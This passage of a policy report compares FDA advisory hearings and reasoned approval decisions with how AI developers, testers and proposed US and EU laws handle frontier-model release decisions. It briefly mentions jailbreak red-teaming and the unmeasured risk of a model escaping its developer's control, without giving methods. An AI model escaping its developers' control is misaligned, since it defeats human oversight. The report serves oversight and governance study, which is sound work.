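- In June, a committee unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had refused even to review earlier in the year (Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).
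- On July 23, a panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked (Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).
- On July 29, a panel decided that Capricor hadn't proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA had cancelled an earlier meeting on this therapy in 2025 and then rejected it.
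- On July 30, a panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug over the concerns of FDA scientists, after two earlier rejections (Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

The FDA has therefore not abandoned hearings, but whether a drug gets one seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. The drug centre had five directors in 2025, and only some of them supported the committees. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the agency was again under an acting commissioner on December 1, 2026. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job that career staff used to do, so it is worth checking who sat on a recent committee as well as how it voted.

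### What a hearing adds to a document

A company chooses which questions its report answers, but at a hearing it has to answer other people's questions on the record, usually while the regulator can still refuse approval. AstraZeneca could present delayed cancer growth as its main result, but it couldn't stop the committee from asking whether earlier treatment was better than waiting. At a similar hearing on Claude Mythos 5.2, someone could have asked Anthropic what biology score would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. METR's questions have had some of this effect. For example, they led Anthropic to correct its account of a model's training, but METR asked them in private.

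A hearing also makes the regulator defend its position. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that FDA staff published their criticisms of the vaccine data two days before the Moderna vote. The committee heard the case and still backed the vaccine unanimously. The FDA handled its dispute with UniQure, which makes a treatment for Huntington's disease, differently. In March 2026 a senior official criticised the treatment at a private press conference on condition of anonymity. Patients and doctors had no chance to question the official, who also dismissed advisory committees as slow and costly and said their members "do not do their homework."

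Some evidence suggests that the discussion itself helps. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used meeting transcripts to build a statistical model of how committee members learn from one another, and found that deliberation made the members' decisions significantly more accurate. The result depends on how well the model represents what members know, because nobody can rerun a meeting without the discussion.

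People who value the committees disagree about whether they should vote. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in 2023 that the point was to get advice and "not to produce gladiator votes", according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. He thought full-time civil servants should decide on approval. CSPI (2024), the consumer group where Ulrich and Lurie work, replied in testimony to the FDA that a vote makes the committee face the same choice as the agency and doesn't stop members from explaining their views. In a survey of more than 400 current and former members, 95% wanted to keep voting on benefits and risks (Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*).

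For outside readers, CSPI has the better argument, because a discussion without a vote can let each side claim that the experts agreed with it. But the peptide meeting shows that a public vote can still go in favour of weak evidence, so the members' reasons matter more than the count. The committee also has to be asked the right question, as the FDA showed when it approved aducanumab on a ground its committee had never debated.

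### The nearest AI equivalents

Several bodies do part of what an FDA committee does, but none of them questions a developer in public about a named model before its release.

| Body | Considers one named model before release? | Sees confidential evidence? | Meets in public? | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Not routinely | Sometimes, through requests or subpoenas | Usually | On bills and reports, not releases |
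| EU scientific panel | Not required to | Can ask the Commission to obtain it | No requirement to | Decides whether to send alerts, not on releases |
| US President's science council | No | Reviewing developers' test data is not its role | Generally, with closed parts | On its own advice, not releases |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Yes, for major models | Yes | No | No published votes on releases |
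| International network of AI institutes | No; joint tests have used released models | Depends on what developers and members share | Mostly by invitation | Not on releases |

**Legislative hearings** are the closest in form to open expert hearings. The questioners don't work for the company, the session is usually public, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress can face prosecution. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, he couldn't choose the questions. But he was there to discuss AI policy in general, and the senators had no file of test results on an upcoming model. Members of Congress also tend to question witnesses in rounds of about five minutes, and few of them could challenge an estimate of a model's hacking ability without expert help.

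**The EU's scientific panel** has more of the necessary expertise. The AI Act set it up to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. It can have up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model. Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can raise a concern without waiting for the regulator to ask. But the Act doesn't require the panel to hold open hearings, and the AI Office may not get the full Model Report until the model is on the market.

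**The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology** is subject to the same federal law on open meetings as the FDA's committees, but it advises the president on policy and doesn't review products. It would also be a poor independent check on CAISI's work. The January 2025 order that re-established the council made the president's science adviser a co-chair, and the commerce secretary invited the current adviser, Michael Kratsios, and other officials to help manage CAISI.

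**Company bodies** have the best timing because they can act before a release. In 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, the authority to delay a release over safety concerns, whereas an FDA committee can only advise. But the public doesn't see the OpenAI committee's questions, the answers or any minority view, so a reader can't tell whether it examined a model closely or accepted the staff's conclusion. A company can also close an advisory body that becomes inconvenient. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after protests about its membership.

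**The international network of government AI institutes**, launched in 2024, works on shared testing methods. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which had been public for months. Exercises like this can show that two institutes get different scores from the same model, which helps check the tests, but participants don't question the developer or advise anyone on a release.

A federal regulator like those some bills in Congress propose could convene a panel with all these features. A developer could also invite one voluntarily, but the hearing would add little to its system card unless the developer gave up control over the questions and the transcript.

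### Danger, speed and conflicts of interest

The most serious objection is that a public hearing could reveal how to misuse a model. The FDA's rules on closed sessions partly address this. A committee can hear trade secrets and confidential data in private, but under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Portions of advisory committee meetings*, any summary fit for release must be presented in the open. The FDA must also keep the closed part as short as possible and announce the reason for it. The regulation bars the agency from closing a whole meeting, though Daval and colleagues found two in 12 years that were closed to the public.

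An AI panel could work in a similar way. It could discuss sample sizes, thresholds, the testers' access and the developer's reasoning in public, study jailbreaks and weapons-related transcripts in private, and then return to vote in public. Separating the public material from the private would be harder than it is for drugs, because the experts may disagree about the very details of a biology transcript that are too dangerous to publish. FDA committee members are also not allowed to reveal individual opinions or vote counts from a closed session. If most of an AI hearing were closed, the public would learn little more than it does from METR's redacted assessments.

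Speed is also a problem. The FDA aims to tell a sponsor about a hearing roughly 55 business days ahead, or 77 calendar days. Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos 69 days after the date on its system card for version 5.1. At the FDA's pace, a committee could still have been preparing to discuss one version when the next came out. But the FDA doesn't hold a hearing on every drug, and an AI panel wouldn't need one for every update. It could meet when a developer says that a model has crossed a new danger threshold, or hold a regular hearing on a risk report that covers several models. Regular hearings would often come after release, so they would be a weaker check, but they could still affect the next model.

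It would also be hard to find enough experts without conflicts of interest. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, receive its research funding or hope to work there. The FDA has the same difficulty. From June 2018 to September 2024, it granted 24 financial waivers to members of its cancer committee, the most of any committee in its drug centre. Across all its committees, however, no more than about 4% of participants received waivers in any year from 2015 to 2024. An AI panel might need waivers for a larger share of its members at first. It could publish each waiver with the reason, as the FDA does, and also disclose the looser ties that the FDA keeps confidential.

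None of these objections is a reason a developer couldn't answer public questions about evidence it has already published. An expert could ask about the total used to calculate a percentage, the reason for a changed threshold or the choice of tests without making anyone reveal dangerous details.

### Verdicts on open hearings

Staff at the government institutes don't count as outside experts for the institutes' reports, just as FDA reviewers don't count as members of an advisory committee.

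| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval package, after a committee meeting on the deciding issue | Present | Outside experts question the sponsor and the FDA in public and explain their votes before the decision |
| FDA approval package, no committee meeting | Absent | The public sees the FDA's own reviews but no questions from outside experts |
| Anthropic's risk reports, read with METR's reviews | Partial | METR publishes detailed advice, but after release and without a public session |
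| Risk report with no published review | Absent | No outside expert's questions or advice are public |
| System card with an outside tester's own section | Partial | Readers can see the tester's findings, as in METR's section on Opus 5.5, but not a public exchange with the developer |
| Other system cards | Absent | The developer alone describes what outside experts found |
| UK AISI or CAISI report | Absent | Neither institute puts its findings to outside experts in an open hearing |
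| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum | Absent | The developer must describe the extent of third parties' involvement but not their advice |
| Public summary of an EU Model Report, minimum under the code | Absent | The company doesn't have to publish outside experts' views or answer their questions in public |

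## Tracing the evidence to a decision

An FDA file ends with an official's decision and the reasons for it. A system card reflects the developer's decision to release the model, but readers may have to search 200 pages for the reasons and may not find them.

### How the FDA weighs benefits and risks

Since 2012, federal law has required the FDA to weigh a new drug's benefits and risks within a structured framework. Reviewers fill in a table that covers the disease, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. One column is for evidence and uncertainties, and the other is for conclusions and reasons.

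The first two topics favoured approval of aducanumab. Alzheimer's is fatal, and the drugs on sale in 2021 treated only its symptoms, so officials could accept more uncertainty than they would for a hay fever drug. They had to weigh the expected benefit of removing plaque against the brain swelling and bleeding seen on patients' scans. The label therefore included instructions to scan patients before treatment and again before the seventh and twelfth infusions. The FDA left the main uncertainty, whether patients would decline more slowly, to the follow-up trial.

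Companies do not always meet such conditions. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024 and ended the new trial early. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies. Another 8 (9%) were under FDA review. AI developers also make promises about what they will do after release, so the next system card is worth checking to see whether they kept them.

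### Five things to find in an AI report

To follow a release decision, a reader needs to know the threshold, the result, the judgment, who made it, and what result would have changed it. The table shows which of these appear in the FDA's file on aducanumab and in Anthropic's report of its judgment about Claude Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons.

| | Aducanumab | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
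| Threshold | Strong evidence of an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit | CB-2: the model could in effect replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons |
| Result | Less plaque in both trials, slower decline in one | Most participants said they needed the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Judgment | Good enough for accelerated approval, not for standard approval | Below CB-2 |
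| Who decided | Named officials, over a named dissenter | Anthropic |
| What would have changed the decision | Partly clear: the case depended on the drug's effect on plaque | Unclear: outsiders don't know what score would have met CB-2 |

The last row is the hardest to fill in for most AI reports. If a developer doesn't say what result would have stopped the release, readers can't tell whether any result would have. When a company publishes a clear threshold, outsiders can notice if it ignores that threshold, as they did with xAI's coding model.

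Clear thresholds are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Low scores are understandable in a young field, but a company that copied the best current practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

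AI developers sometimes identify the decision-maker by job title. Earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy gave the final judgment to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and OpenAI's leaders decide after hearing from its Safety Advisory Group. A title shows who is accountable, but at the FDA, Dunn and Stein also signed their own explanations of why they found the evidence on aducanumab sufficient.

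When a model crosses a threshold, the decision to release it depends on its safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking risk and still released it. To follow that decision, a reader needs to know how strong the safeguards had to be and how OpenAI established that they were strong enough.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. System cards describe a model's abilities at length but usually don't include a similar comparison. Developers ask whether the remaining risk is low enough, a test that either a major advance or a minor update can pass or fail.

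### What the EU and California make companies justify

The EU code comes closer to the FDA's approach than any American law does. Its Safety and Security chapter requires a company to decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, using defined risk tiers and a margin for error. The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

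The company must then use the Model Report to justify in detail why it accepted the risks, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators. These requirements cover nearly everything in the table above, including the question system cards most often leave open, which is when the justification would fail.

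The company makes the judgment itself, and no official has to approve it before release. The public summary doesn't have to include the justification, so a European official could trace a release decision that a journalist with only the summary could not.

SB 53 requires less. A large developer's framework must describe how the company takes its risk assessments and safeguards into account when it decides to deploy a model, but the law doesn't require the developer's transparency report to explain why it deployed the model, and no official approves the decision. A company could report a serious risk accurately, follow its own framework and lawfully release the model. Readers can often find the threshold in the framework and the result in the report, but they may have to infer how the company weighed one against the other in deciding to release the model.

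### Do companies act on outside evaluations?

Outside testers can find a danger without anyone acting on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines how often a response is publicly visible. They collected 449 evaluation reports published from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, then narrowed down the findings:

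| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's predefined criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 25 (14%) |

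A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. The other 154 significant findings (86%) had no such response. Casper and his colleagues documented some policy response to a slightly larger share of findings, 40 of the 211 adverse ones (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

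The study connected 14% of significant findings to an adequate response, but companies may have fixed other problems without saying so. UK and US testers, for example, told Anthropic about their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. If Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard in response, the study would have counted it only if the company had publicly credited the testers. A company could also credit outsiders for a change it had already planned. The study is therefore good evidence about what outsiders can trace, but weak evidence about how much evaluations influence developers.

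A drug company that receives a complete response letter must address the listed deficiencies if it still wants approval. Casper and his colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of drugs, food, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up would help. Until such procedures exist, readers can search a developer's next system card for a problem that an outside tester found.

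### Where drug approval fits AI badly

FDA-style approval depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell doubt frontier AI meets yet. A drug is an identifiable molecule with an identifiable sponsor, and a company has to notify the FDA before testing it on people. Selling a drug in secret is hard because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it. Reviewers also know most of what can go wrong. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and trials are often large enough to estimate its frequency.

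An AI model is harder to define than a drug because a customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks. Regulators would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. The company that adds the tools may know too little about the original model to test it properly. A developer could also move its work to a country with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell are most concerned about measuring the risks. Experts can describe some dangers but can't give them a probability, and other dangers may not have occurred to anyone. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try scenarios that people have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

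Some obstacles to applying the FDA's standard of proof to AI have become smaller since 2024. METR now has staff with employee-like access to Anthropic, so outsiders can see more of a developer's testing. Hacking tests have also improved and now show, step by step, how far a model gets through a simulated attack. But nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and this remains the best reason to doubt that an AI regulator could copy the FDA's standard.

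Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI, noting that the FDA's powers took decades to develop. The 1906 food and drug law let the government act against drugs already on sale but not block new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and Congress didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators could likewise learn what to measure in AI through lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, but a catastrophe might happen while they are still learning.

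### What the AI Now Institute would borrow

The AI Now Institute focuses more on how the FDA makes companies produce knowledge. Drug companies study how their products work partly because they can't sell them without evidence, and over time this requirement created a field of expertise. The institute thinks AI needs the same pressure because developers have commercial reasons to keep their systems opaque. It also thinks regulators should make AI companies prove their products' benefits, as drug companies must, instead of taking the benefits for granted and debating only the harms.

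The institute would apply FDA methods mainly to specific uses of AI, because a regulator can test whether a tool for reading X-rays is safe and effective but can't easily list everything that might go wrong with the general-purpose model it is built on. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide. It would still require documentation of the underlying model, including its training data, because anyone evaluating the X-ray tool needs it.

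This supports using FDA documents as a standard for judging AI reports more than it supports creating an FDA for AI. But the institute also sees approval as the point where a regulator has the most influence, because a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense but can't sell an unapproved product. If drug companies produce such good evidence because they could be refused approval, publication rules alone probably won't get equally good evidence from AI developers.

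### Four objections to the comparison

Developers can release a new version of a model in less time than the FDA takes to review a drug. This is a good argument against FDA-length approval for every version, but a weak one against published reviews, because developers already publish long reports on launch day and a reviewer could concentrate on what had changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a required review before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

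**Some risks arise before release.** An abandoned drug can be stored without endangering many people, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer could use it to speed up research on a more dangerous one. Approval and published reviews would come too late to address these risks if they began only at release. A regulator could require approval earlier, perhaps before a large training run or before internal use. Reviews could also appear on a regular schedule, as Anthropic's risk reports do, though a developer would probably have to redact more about an unreleased model.

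**A general-purpose model has no defined use or patient group.** The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, and the people who might benefit are mostly the people who bear the risk. An AI model has millions of uses, and its worst accidents could kill people who have never used it. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would nevertheless set a standard based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

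Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and the feared accident would cost $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected cost only if the chance of an accident is below 1%. Testers who saw no accident in 100 independent and realistic trials could rule out only chances above about 3%, so they couldn't tell whether the risk was low enough. This is a strong reason not to give a regulator approval power based on such a calculation. The same uncertainty makes published reviews more useful, because other experts need to examine the reasoning.

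Reviewers may depend on the industry they review. Company fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug programme. The AI Now Institute objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay, which could give them leverage. The objection applies to both approval and published reviews, since a reviewer under pressure might approve a weak product and write a soft review to justify it. But publication also partly remedies the problem, because it lets outsiders see when an agency overrules its own reviewers, as the FDA did with Massie. AI evaluators depend on the industry in a different way, because they need access to its models.

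Taken together, these are stronger objections to copying the FDA's approval power than to copying its published reviews.

### The federal bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

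| Bill | Stage | Power over release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced December 3 | Developers need approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised version released in November | The government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
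| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft released December 2 | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three bills would create a public body with power over releases, but Hashim and colleagues don't describe any of them as requiring that body to publish its reasons for each decision.

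The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval. Under general administrative law, a federal agency that denies a written application must usually tell the applicant briefly why. A developer refused a licence would therefore probably learn the reasons, but the public might not, and the rule doesn't cover approvals. Under similar conditions, the FDA's refusal letters stayed mostly private for decades.

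Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients. Trahan's later revision instead sets a federal minimum and also addresses catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

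The U.S. House of Representatives text from July requires the regulator to publish its reasons for one kind of decision. At least every two years, the regulator must review the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, and publish its conclusion and the basis for it. Those reasons would explain why the law covers a company, but not why a model was safe enough to release.

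Under the July text, assessors also have a good reason to put objections in writing. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. But it would send its assessments to the government through a secure channel, so a written objection wouldn't necessarily become public.

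Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises more transparency from the laboratories, due process and civil penalties, but doesn't mention publishing the regulator's reasons for its decisions. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. During that period, the government could again halt a model without publishing a review, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

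*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would also be a public body, and it would presumably have to decide which systems fall under the ban. Developers and the public would want to know how it made those decisions, but Barrett's summary doesn't mention a duty to publish its reasons.

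Congress could close this gap in any of the bills by copying the FDA's rule, which would require the regulator to publish a summary review like the FDA's soon after each decision. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking for comments on their text.

### Verdicts on reasoned decisions

| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval package | Present | Named officials state the legal standard, weigh benefits and risks, and answer contrary evidence |
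| FDA complete response letter | Partial | The agency explains the deficiencies but doesn't publish the reviews behind them |
| System card | Partial | The developer gives results and a judgment, but often not the result that would have changed it |
| Risk report | Partial | The developer argues for a risk rating in detail, but the line between ratings is unclear |
| UK AISI or CAISI report | Absent | The institutes report findings but neither decide on a release nor recommend one |
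| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum for large developers | Partial | Readers can compare the results with the framework's thresholds, but the developer needn't explain its decision |
| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum for other frontier developers | Absent | The seven basic facts include nothing about risk |
| Public summary of an EU Model Report, minimum under the code | Absent | The justification for accepting the risks goes to the AI Office |
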